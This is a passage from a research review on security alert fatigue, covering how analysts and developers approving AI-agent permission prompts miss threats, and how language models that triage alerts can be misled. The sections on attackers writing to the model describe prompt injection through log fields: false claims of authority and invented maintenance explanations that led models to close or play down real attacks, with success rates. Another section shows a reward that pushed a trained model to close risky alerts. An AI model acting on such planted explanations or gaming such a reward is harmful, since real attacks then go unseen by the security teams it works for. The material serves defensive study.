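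These interviews explain how false alarms affect trust, but they don't measure how many attacks analysts miss as a result. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, and most of the centres were in the security industry. The researchers note that a 2019 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked twelve full-time analysts at a European security operations centre to examine six cases from their own workplace, decide whether each alarm was real and explain why. The analysts were right in 83% of their decisions, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain correctly.

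The study did not test whether fatigue caused the poor explanations, and it covered only twelve people in one centre. Still, an analyst who closes a harmless alarm for the wrong reason may later close a real one that looks similar. If the analyst also writes an exception to stop the alarm from recurring, the exception may cover the wrong activity.

### The ignored alarm at Target

In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from Target, the American retailer. Alahmadi and colleagues write that Target had recently spent $1.6 million on a tool that detected the attackers' malware. Target's security staff in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because teams that see many false alarms don't trust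 a tool to act alone.

Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. By that account, the team misjudged the warning. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the new tool, but it isn't clear from this case that earlier false alarms caused the mistake.

### People who approve an agent's commands

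Permission prompts from AI agents create a similar burden, but the reviewer is usually a software developer in the middle of other work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

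Three-quarters of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. But this is self-reported, and the researchers suspect that more people have become careless than admit it.

Anthropic's 2026 experiment provides the best measurement of what people actually do. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was an evaluation, but did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing harmful. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier:

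| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

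The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits alert fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain why they missed 83% at the start. They may have arrived with the habit of approving prompts, or may not have cared much about the outcome. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts, and those who did may have been clicking faster from the beginning.

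Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and developers might be more careful when guarding their own code. The planted commands were also obvious, which probably helped the classifier. In Anthropic's earlier test on real sessions, auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions. The experiment is strong evidence that routine prompts can fail badly, but the gap between people and the classifier may be smaller in ordinary work.

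Anthropic's usage data suggest the same thing. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but many users have stopped looking altogether. By June 2026, 62% had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They evidently read some questions with care, although they often reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they spotted a danger.

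Even an attentive reader can't judge some prompts well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not contain enough information for a sensible decision.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether letting people write their own rules in advance helps them control an agent. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and those who wrote rules blocked fewer unauthorised actions than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. Most of their rules told the system to ask, so the decisions came back as prompts, and people then approved most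 of the actions that went too far.

### Attackers who send prompts on purpose

An attacker can also create the fatigue. Uber described such an attack after a breach in September 2022. The attacker had a contractor's password, which Uber thought the attacker had probably bought from criminals after malware infected the contractor's own device. Each login attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The requests blocked the attacker at first, but the attacker kept trying until the contractor accepted one.

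A real attack triggered every one of these prompts, so none was a false alarm. Repetition still wore down the defence, because the contractor had to refuse every prompt and the attacker needed only one approval.

AI agents could give attackers another way to do this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also says that researchers at Google DeepMind predict attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

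### Exclusions that outlive their reason

Security teams also respond to false alarms by changing the rules. Suppose a rule raises an alert whenever a program copies the staff password database, and the nightly backup sets it off. Without the rule, the team would miss real thefts, so it usually keeps the rule and adds an exclusion, which stops the backup program from triggering it.

The danger depends on how the exclusion identifies that program. If it checks only the file name, it also excludes an attacker's program with the same name. If it also requires the program to be in a protected system folder, the attacker first needs permission to write to that folder.

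In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Their program compared successive versions of each rule and found 1,642 added exclusions, which make a rule ignore more activity, and 304 withdrawals, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 86% ended up ignoring more than when they started.

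The researchers also estimate that 87% of exclusions remain in force after three years. When maintainers did remove an exclusion, they did so within the first year 76% of the time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that this is because people normally review a rule when it raises an alert. An exclusion stops the alert, so nothing reminds the team to check whether the reason for it still applies. The rule may still ignore a backup program's name long after the team has stopped using the program.

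One rule in the collection is meant to detect programs that tamper with Windows backup copies, as ransomware does before encrypting files. In October 2022, a maintainer excluded from the rule the folder where Windows installs most applications. Users were told in a comment to replace the folder with the exact programs they needed to exclude. Three and a half years later the exclusion was unchanged, and every organisation that copied the rule without editing it had the same gap.

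Maintainers also did not remove the riskiest exclusions sooner. Some attack techniques are covered by only one rule, so no other rule can catch what an exclusion in that rule lets through. Exclusions in these rules lasted about as long as the others, but there were only 71 of them, too few to rule out a modest difference.

A program without special privileges could match 64% of the file paths and names in the exclusions just by choosing its file name. Matching another 33% required permission to write to a protected folder. The researchers recommend starting a review with the 12% that are both easy to match and broad, such as those that cover a whole folder. They would leave alone the 18% that name a single file in a protected place. They also suggest giving each exclusion a review date, so that somebody has to decide whether to keep it.

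The study shows that the gaps exist, but not that attackers have used them. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so a company that tunes rules only for its own network may do it differently. A broad exclusion may also be right for a company that runs the excluded software everywhere. The program that found the exclusions also made mistakes. One of the researchers hand-checked a sample of the changes it had identified, and about 83% of those clear enough to judge were new exclusions.

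### Whether risk-based alerting helps

Risk-based alerting tries to reduce the burden without making rules ignore anything. It gives each alert a score based partly on what else is happening, so analysts can read the most suspicious ones first. Canale's combined signals, described earlier, are a version of this. Companies had reported large benefits, including one that cut its alerts by 80%, but nobody had tested the method systematically.

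Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five possible signs that an alert is real:

- The rule's author gave it a high severity level.
- Many alerts concern the same computer within a short time.
- Several different rules fire for that computer.
- The alert is of a rare type.
- The alert does not recur at regular intervals.

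They scored each sign from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average. They set the weights for each of eight datasets using the other seven, so that the weights weren't tuned to the test data.

The main measure was the chance that a randomly chosen real alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. The best single sign of a real alert was several different rules firing within about an hour, which averaged 0.87.

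Rarity and irregular timing did not do significantly better than chance. This seems to conflict with Canale's simulation, in which giving less weight to common signals removed about 90% of false alarms. The datasets may explain some of the difference. In one of them, 98% of the alerts came from the attack, so attack alerts were not rare.

The two datasets with the smallest share of real alerts are more informative about ordinary work. The table assumes that analysts can read only the highest-ranked tenth of the alerts:

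| Dataset | Real alerts in total | Found when ranked by severity | Found with combined score | False alarms read with combined score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIT-ADS, network alerts, 4 days | 44 | 29 | 43 | about 876 |
| DEDALE, Windows alerts, 27 days | 51 | 8 | 50 | about 132 |

In both cases, the combined score would have led analysts to nearly all the real alerts. For DEDALE, they would have read about five false alarms a day, which is manageable. For AIT-ADS, they would have read more than 200 a day, and about 95% of the alerts they read would still have been false. Better ranking can therefore greatly reduce how much analysts have to read and still leave a steady stream of false alarms that makes them stop paying attention.

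The best version also uses alerts that arrive after the one it is scoring, which delays the result by about half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.75. A team that needs to stop a theft in progress would have to work with only those earlier alerts, and would lose most of the advantage over ranking by severity.

An attacker who knows the method could spread an attack over a longer period, repeat actions at regular intervals or create a noisy distraction elsewhere. Uetz and colleagues expect these tactics to work only partly, because a single step often sets off several rules at once, but they didn't test such an attacker. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The method did very well on the eighth, which came from a real company where the researchers staged the attack themselves.

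Uetz and colleagues assumed that fewer false alarms would reduce analysts' fatigue, but did not measure it. The assumption is reasonable, though analysts who distrust the scores might keep checking the low-ranked alerts. The researchers call for studies with working analysts to find out.

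## Letting a language model close alerts

Even with better ranking, analysts still have false alarms to read. A language model can read the events behind each alert, along with facts such as who was on call that night, and close the harmless alerts so that analysts see only the rest.

*CORTEX* (2025) reports that earlier automated systems, including one that learned to close harmless alerts by imitating analysts, reduced workload while missing few attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on 135 alerts from two public datasets. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and most of the real attacks, but the sets were small and no attacker was trying to mislead the model. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a few of the 87 main studies in their survey tested AI alert screening in a working security team.

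In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 practitioners, participants said their concern had shifted from false alarms to the attacks they might miss by relying too heavily on a language model.

### Attacks lost after detection

Canale measured this risk by adding a language model to the simulated company's detection system. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and background facts such as the person's role and usual hours. It returned a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the events it relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

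In the scored part of a two-day run, the detector had found 39 of 73 attacks. The table shows what two of Google's models then did with the alerts:

| | False alarms a day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

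Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed up to 44% of the detected attacks from the analysts' queue. A team would miss this loss if it tracked only the number of closed alerts, which would show a large saving in work, and the share of remaining alerts that were real, which rose from 57% to 88%.

Counting wrongly closed alerts isn't enough either, because one attack can raise several. Suppose two attacks raise five alerts each and the model closes five of the ten. Analysts can still find both attacks if some alerts from each stay open, but they never hear of an attack if the model closes all five of its alerts. Canale therefore counted an attack as lost only when the model had closed every alert about it. A working team would need to plant test attacks or recheck alerts to estimate how many attacks are lost.

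The models read real traces of an attack and judged them harmless. Every event they cited was in the material. Background facts raised the share of all attacks that flash-lite kept from 21% to 30%. Letting it search for more evidence itself raised the share to 47%, but also raised false alarms from 2.7 to 18.7 a day.

### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, examined how models search for evidence. Their test, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs from an attack on a test network. The model starts with one alert and decides what to look up before it dismisses the alert or passes it on. They compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

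The simplest method, which made up to three searches and then decided, did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst dismissed 70.2%. A method that chose each search based on the result of the last one dismissed 99% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, and 30% when at least one returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the model looked up the wrong account or the wrong hour.

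Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. The first gathers evidence and proposes a decision, the second looks for objections without seeing the first one's reasoning, and the third decides. The third agent can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was sufficiently complete. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack.

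These figures come from an easy sample. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. A second recording, with different attacks, is a better test. On that recording, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

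The debate between agents may also matter less than the first agent's instructions for gathering evidence, which include treating an empty search as an open question. On a subset of 300 alerts, this agent working by itself caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. Adding the other two agents reduced the false alarms from five to one.

These results are measured per alert, but all 225 attack alerts came from a single campaign. Even the worst method passed 67 of them to analysts, so they would have learned of the campaign. However, AIDA missed one of the two alerts about the attacker gaining higher privileges, a more serious step than the web scanning that produced most of the others.

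### Attackers who write to the model

Much of the text in a security log comes from the attacker. A web server records the URL a visitor requests, a login service records the username they try, and an access system records the reason they give for needing access. Anyone who sends such a request can therefore put text in front of a model that reads the logs. This is a form of prompt injection that doesn't require anyone to open a document.

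Plain commands inserted by an attacker rarely get a language model to close an alert. Canale added standard commands, such as an order to classify the activity as harmless, and compared each case with the same case without them. With commands in every field the attacker could write to, flash-lite closed one extra attack and kept three open that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed no extra attacks.

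Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that other kinds of text work much better. They tested an older, small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, on 120 synthetic records of attacks for each combination of task, text and defence. The table shows how often the added text succeeded:

| Task and added text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with a keyword filter | Marked, with fixed answer formats |
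|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classify: plain command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classify: false claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify: imitation of system output | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise: plain command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summarise: false claim of authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise: imitation of system output | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |

A plain command never made the model classify an attack as harmless, so it could evidently recognise these attacks. A false claim that a security administrator had approved the activity changed how it assessed the same evidence. Summaries were more vulnerable because the model could omit the attack or play it down without calling it harmless. In the 96% case, no summary contained a "benign" label, so a check for that label alone would have missed every successful manipulation.

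Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, reported higher rates. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained hostile text, and the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Hostile text counted as successful if it hid an attack, created a false alarm, leaked information or took over the model's output, so this figure isn't comparable with the share of attacks whose alerts a model closes. Combining input filtering, stronger instructions and output checks cut the success rate by about 90%, to 8.4%.

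Pandey and Bhujang used fixed texts. Canale simulated an adaptive attacker with a second language model, which wrote text for the fields an attacker controls, saw only the verdict and tried again:

| | Closed with no added text | Others closed after one attempt | After four attempts | After eight attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 6 of 27 (22%) | 10 of 27 (37%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
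| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 4 of 24 (17%) | 4 of 24 (17%) | Not tested |

The successful texts gave an ordinary explanation for the activity instead of issuing commands. They cited, for example, an urgent repair that another team had authorised, a routine health check or maintenance under a ticket number. *ALIBI* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that analyse malware, which still detected the suspicious evidence but interpreted it as harmless.

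Canale had already instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. That doesn't protect against a false explanation, because an explanation isn't an instruction. An explanation is useful evidence only if something outside the attacker's control confirms it, such as a lookup showing that the ticket exists and covers this action.

An outside attacker usually can't see whether an alert was closed, so the results after one attempt are probably more realistic than those after eight. But an attacker could rehearse against a similar model beforehand. Repeated attempts are also risky for the attacker, since more than 80% of them led the model to call the activity malicious. The 17% for Gemini 4 comes from only four successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 36%. Some of those successes may be due to chance, because the model's answers vary between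 identical runs.

Other software in a company may shorten or rewrite a field before a model reads it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* describes tests of which fields carry an attacker's text all the way through a real enterprise system. Such text can hide an attack, start decoy investigations, or stop the model from reaching any conclusion.

### Deciding in advance what the model may close

Canale first tried restricting when the model could close an alert, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's own confidence had to be at least 0.9 and the detector's risk score had to be below 0.9. This caught six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

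A second design combined these limits with the better detector described earlier, which links related accounts and devices. It handles each alert in this order:

1. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts.
2. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more also go to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model reads the rest, and can close one only with a confidence of at least 0.9.

In the first three simulated worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Only the other 25 were exposed to its judgement. After fixing the design, Canale generated three new worlds and tested it again:

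| With Gemini 4 | First three worlds | Three new worlds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks detected | 127 | 128 |
| Attacks exposed to the model | 25 | 23 |
| Attacks lost | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms a day without the model | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| False alarms a day with the model | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The new worlds are the fairer test. The model lost 17% of the attacks that depended on it there, so its judgement was still unreliable, but these losses were only 3% of all detected attacks. The earlier result of zero losses in 25 offers limited reassurance, because it is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%.

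The results depend on the detector as well as the policy. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the simpler detector and 67% with the better one, with the same number of false alarms. In the first three worlds, removing the limits on what the model could close would have lost four attacks and avoided 2.5 false alarms a day. Applying the risk limit before the model instead of afterwards changed no decisions, since the model could never have closed alerts above the limit, but it saved 19% of the model calls and got the riskiest alerts to analysts sooner.

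Duplicate alerts also helped. In the first three worlds, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but every attack still had at least one other alert because the detector had spread the evidence across linked accounts and devices. Counting wrongly closed alerts in these worlds would have greatly overstated how dangerous the system was.

The same duplication protected against false explanations. The adaptive attacker targeted seven exposed attacks and hid none of them. It twice persuaded Gemini 4 to close an alert, but both times another alert, which the attacker couldn't write to, remained. Seven attacks are too few to show that the design is safe, since the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. The simulated attacker changed only the text, whereas a real one might try to keep the risk score below 0.9 so that the model would make more of the decisions.

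### A reward that favours closing

Some organisations can't send their logs to an outside company, so Canale also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, that they could run themselves. The model first went through supervised training, learning from alerts labelled with the correct answers. It then went through reinforcement learning, where it answered each alert eight times and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely.

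Leaving aside a smaller reward for citing the right events, the rewards were:

| Model's answer | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign (close it) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose an alert has a probability p of being an attack. The average reward for each answer is

close: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

review: 0.5p

malicious: p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

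Closing an alert has a higher expected reward than sending it to review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4. At p = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.4 for closing, 0.15 for review and −0.05 for "malicious". The scoring therefore favors closing an alert that has a 30% chance of being an attack, although most security teams would want to read it. Review has the highest expected reward only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5.

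To test the model on unfamiliar attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of its training. The table shows what each version closed:

| Training | Attack alerts of unseen types | Attack alerts of familiar types | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43–86% | 14–34% | 94–99% |
| Supervised, two passes | 13% | 2% | 89% |

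Reinforcement learning made the model close more alerts of every kind. This may be because the reward taught it to close any alert that seemed less than 40% likely to be an attack, and unfamiliar attacks probably seemed least likely. Canale couldn't confirm this, because the model's answers didn't include its estimate of that probability. The figures for unseen attack types also depend heavily on one type, the use of emergency access with no recorded outage, which produced 56 of the 83 alerts.

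An attempt to fix the reward gave mixed results. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 should make closing worthwhile only when p is below about 0.15. In one pair of runs, the share of unseen attack alerts that the model closed fell from 57% to 43%, but in the other it rose from 68% to 70%.

The training method partly cancels the larger penalty. It scores each of the eight answers to an alert by subtracting their average reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If seven answers send an attack to review and one closes it, the closure scores −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 5, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation and the closure's distance from the average in the same proportion. The size of the penalty affects the scores only when the eight answers earn at least three different rewards.

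Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model close more attack alerts. When the training data included every attack type, it reduced the share that the model closed from 27% to 16%, although Canale ran this version only once. In both setups, for most alerts, all of the model's answers earned the same reward, so it had little to learn from.

The policy that limited Gemini 4 was also weaker with the small models, because they always met its confidence requirement. Every answer in their supervised training data had a confidence of 0.9, so they reported 0.9 every time. With all attack types in its training data, the model with one supervised pass lost 15 of the 25 exposed attacks in the first three worlds, and the version with added reinforcement learning lost four. The model with two supervised passes was more cautious and lost none, even though its training had left out the ten types.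 However, it left 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4.

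## Choosing and combining defences

Both people and language models review alerts better when fewer attacks and false alarms reach them. An organisation can reduce both by changing which signals a system reads, how its model uses them and what that model may decide. It can also plant decoys that honest staff have no reason to touch.

### Dropping or checking writable signals

The simplest defence against forged signals is to stop using the ones attackers can easily forge. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) did this for a malware detector in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They reviewed 13 categories of facts about programs and dropped five that an attacker could easily change without breaking the malware. These included the internet addresses a program contacts, which an attacker can change by renting another server.

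For gatekeeper B, the equivalent defence is to remove self-rated expertise from the inputs. A colleague without the role then scores at most −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, so B refuses them. But the ordinary role holder now scores −3 + 2 + 0.75 = −0.25, and B refuses them too. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −1.25 fixes this, because every role holder scores at least −1. The model then makes the same decisions as a one-line rule about roles, so the organisation could just use that rule instead.

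Protecting a signal helps only if the model relies on it. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks that detect fraud and risky loans. They first let the attack change any field, then only the fields that a customer controls. For online payments, an average of 94 valid records changed the model's decision before the restriction and 4 after it. For loans, the number rose from 2,071 to 2,832, because the model relied heavily on facts that borrowers supply.

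If a writable signal is too useful to drop, the system can check it against a record the attacker doesn't control, such as a repair ticket. This catches invented reasons but not a thief who cites a genuine repair. Somebody also has to keep the records accurate. If 1% of the staff directory is out of date, a check against it will wrongly flag 20 of 2,000 employees.

### Tying access to a device

Attestation replaces a signal that an attacker can copy with proof that depends on a secret key. A recent example is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a draft web standard that protects logged-in sessions. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, describe how Google's Chrome browser uses it:

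1. After the user signs in, the website asks the browser to bind the session to the device.
2. A security chip in the device creates a pair of keys. The browser sends the public key to the website, but the private key can't leave the chip.
3. The website issues a session cookie that soon expires.
4. To get the next cookie, the browser has to prove that it can still use the private key. The chip signs a challenge from the website, which checks the signature with the public key.

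If malware copies the cookie to another computer, the copy works only until it expires. Google reports "a significant reduction in session theft" but gives no figure.

The signature proves only that something on the device can use the key. It doesn't identify the person at the keyboard, so an insider using their own laptop passes the check. Malware on the laptop can pass too. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), warns that any program running as the user will probably be able to request signatures. But an attacker using malware has to work through the victim's device, where security software has a better chance of detecting the attack.

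An attacker can also interfere before the session begins. Malware present at sign-in can bind the session to its own key. Someone with a stolen password can sign in from another computer and bind a new session to that computer, because DBSC starts only after sign-in. A company can prevent this by registering a key in each laptop before handing it out and requiring that key at every sign-in. Some systems also have the chip sign a record of the software the laptop loaded at startup. This can expose a tampered operating system, but not a dishonest employee or malware that arrives later.

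Single sign-on, where one login opens many services, creates another gap. Malware with brief access to a laptop can open a session on a second service and bind it to a key that the attacker can take away. The draft standard closes this gap by having the second service accept only the key from the original login.

DBSC requires little effort from users. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, says that Report URI, a web security service, took just under four months to go from first code to offering DBSC at every login, and that users had nothing to click. Three weeks later, 67.7% of active sessions were bound to a device. The rest used browsers that didn't support DBSC. Most of the service's users are security professionals and developers, so other websites may see a different share. At Report URI's rate, about 650 people in an organisation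 of 2,000 would lack the device-binding signal.

Support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is growing. Chrome on Windows now uses DBSC by default for customers of Google Workspace, Google's office software, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Vercel, a web hosting company, is also introducing it, according to Zorz's *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026).

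The main problems are faults and replacements. Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, describes bugs that logged people out at random, and two that silently turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones. Keys on company laptops also need replacing when the laptops are replaced. If 2,000 laptops last four years each, the help desk registers about two new laptops every working day, and an attacker may pose as an employee who has just received one.

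### Models that added evidence cannot reassure

Suppose a detector adds 3 points of suspicion for a mass download, subtracts 0.1 for each routine action, and raises an alert at 2 points. A thief who downloads the files and then performs 20 routine actions scores 1 and triggers no alert.

Incer and colleagues prevented this with a *monotonic classifier*. If f is the suspicion score, and every signal in x′ is at least as high as in x, the classifier guarantees that

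f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Nothing the attacker adds can lower the score. In the example, routine actions no longer subtract points, so the thief still scores 3.

Gatekeeper B is also monotonic, but a higher score counts in favour of access, so an attacker gains by raising it. A monotonic gatekeeper protects against attackers only if the signals they can add never count in favour of access. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes this as one of two ways to guarantee robustness. The other is to use only features that are hard to change, which works with any model.

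The drawback is that reassuring evidence from honest people no longer counts either. At a 1% false positive rate, Incer and colleagues' detector caught 62% of new malware, about 13% less than an unrestricted model.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured this drawback on 224,965 Android apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from 30 later months. An attacker who knew the model could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. On average, this hid 96.4% of the malware that ordinary detectors had caught, but none of the malware that monotonic detectors had caught.

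The researchers also ran a test in which the attacker altered every malicious app and the altered apps entered the monthly updates. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Type of detector | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, under attack | Monotonic, with or without attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
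| Neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues' design | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

For the older neural network, the monotonic version did worse even under attack, because the ordinary version partly recovered by learning from altered apps. Herzog and colleagues' own design lost 9.7 points without an attack and gained only 1.7 under attack. But the attacker still hid about a quarter of the malware that the ordinary version would have caught. An organisation that fears one determined thief may therefore accept lower average performance in return for the guarantee.

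Their design loses less than the others partly because it uses every feature of an app instead of a selection of 10,000. A monotonic detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features and more. This limitation affected 32% of the malware when 10,000 features were used and 3% when all of them were.

Monotonic models don't stop poisoning, or an attacker who removes incriminating evidence instead of adding harmless evidence. For example, a thief can copy files slowly to avoid the higher suspicion score that a mass download would bring. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the method to activity logs, where each new line can raise suspicion but never lower it. If an organisation monitored its staff this way, each person's score would build up for as long as they worked there, so the detector would have to reset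 the scores every day or week.

### Training against likely changes

Attackers can raise or lower many signals, but the cost differs by signal and direction. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained decision trees to account for these costs. They used 25 signals to detect spam links on Twitter, and rated how expensive it was for an attacker to increase or decrease each one. For example, a spammer can cheaply change the number of web addresses in use, but has little control over how far apart hijacked servers are.

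A decision tree sorts examples by thresholds, such as "more than five web addresses". Ordinary training chooses the thresholds that best separate spam from harmless links. The new method assumes that a spammer can alter examples enough to cross a nearby threshold, and allows larger changes to signals that are easier to change. It then chooses the thresholds that work best against the most damaging changes allowed.

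The researchers tested the trees with a solver that finds the cheapest successful change, so a weak attack couldn't make a model look strong. The table compares ordinary training with three versions that assumed progressively larger changes:

| Training | Cost of a successful attack | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 1× | 0.89% |
| Against small changes | 9.9× | 2.05% |
| Against medium changes | 10.6× | 4.09% |
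| Against the largest changes | 3.4× | 9.62% |

The version trained against small changes is the best choice here, since it gives nearly the full benefit with half the false positives of the next version. It would still add about 11,600 false alarms a day in a detector that judges a million events daily. The attack costs are in units based on the researchers' ratings, so a figure of 9.9 doesn't mean a spammer would pay 9.9 times as much money.

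*Adversarial training* can be used with neural networks as well. Developers alter training examples as an attacker would, then train the model on the altered examples with their correct labels. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found this defence in 18 studies, more than any other, and names reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs as its main limitation. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that adversarial training drastically raised false positives in earlier work on malware.

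Zeng and colleagues scored models under attack from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Adversarial training raised the score on loan data from 0.105 to 0.316, about what the ordinary model achieved without an attack. It brought smaller gains on two fraud datasets and none on a third. The models were trained on the same type and size of changes used in the test, so a different attack might succeed more often. A simpler defence, which replaced extreme values with more typical ones, helped on none of the four datasets.

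### Limiting what the model may decide

Even a well-trained model can give a wrong answer, so designers should also limit what that answer can do. Suppose a system allows a request only if

the written policy allows it AND the model does not object

An attacker who fully controls the model then gains nothing beyond what the policy already grants. The model can still refuse a request or ask for more proof. Its mistakes may waste honest people's time, but they can't open a file to someone the policy excludes. The limits on which alerts a language model may close follow the same principle.

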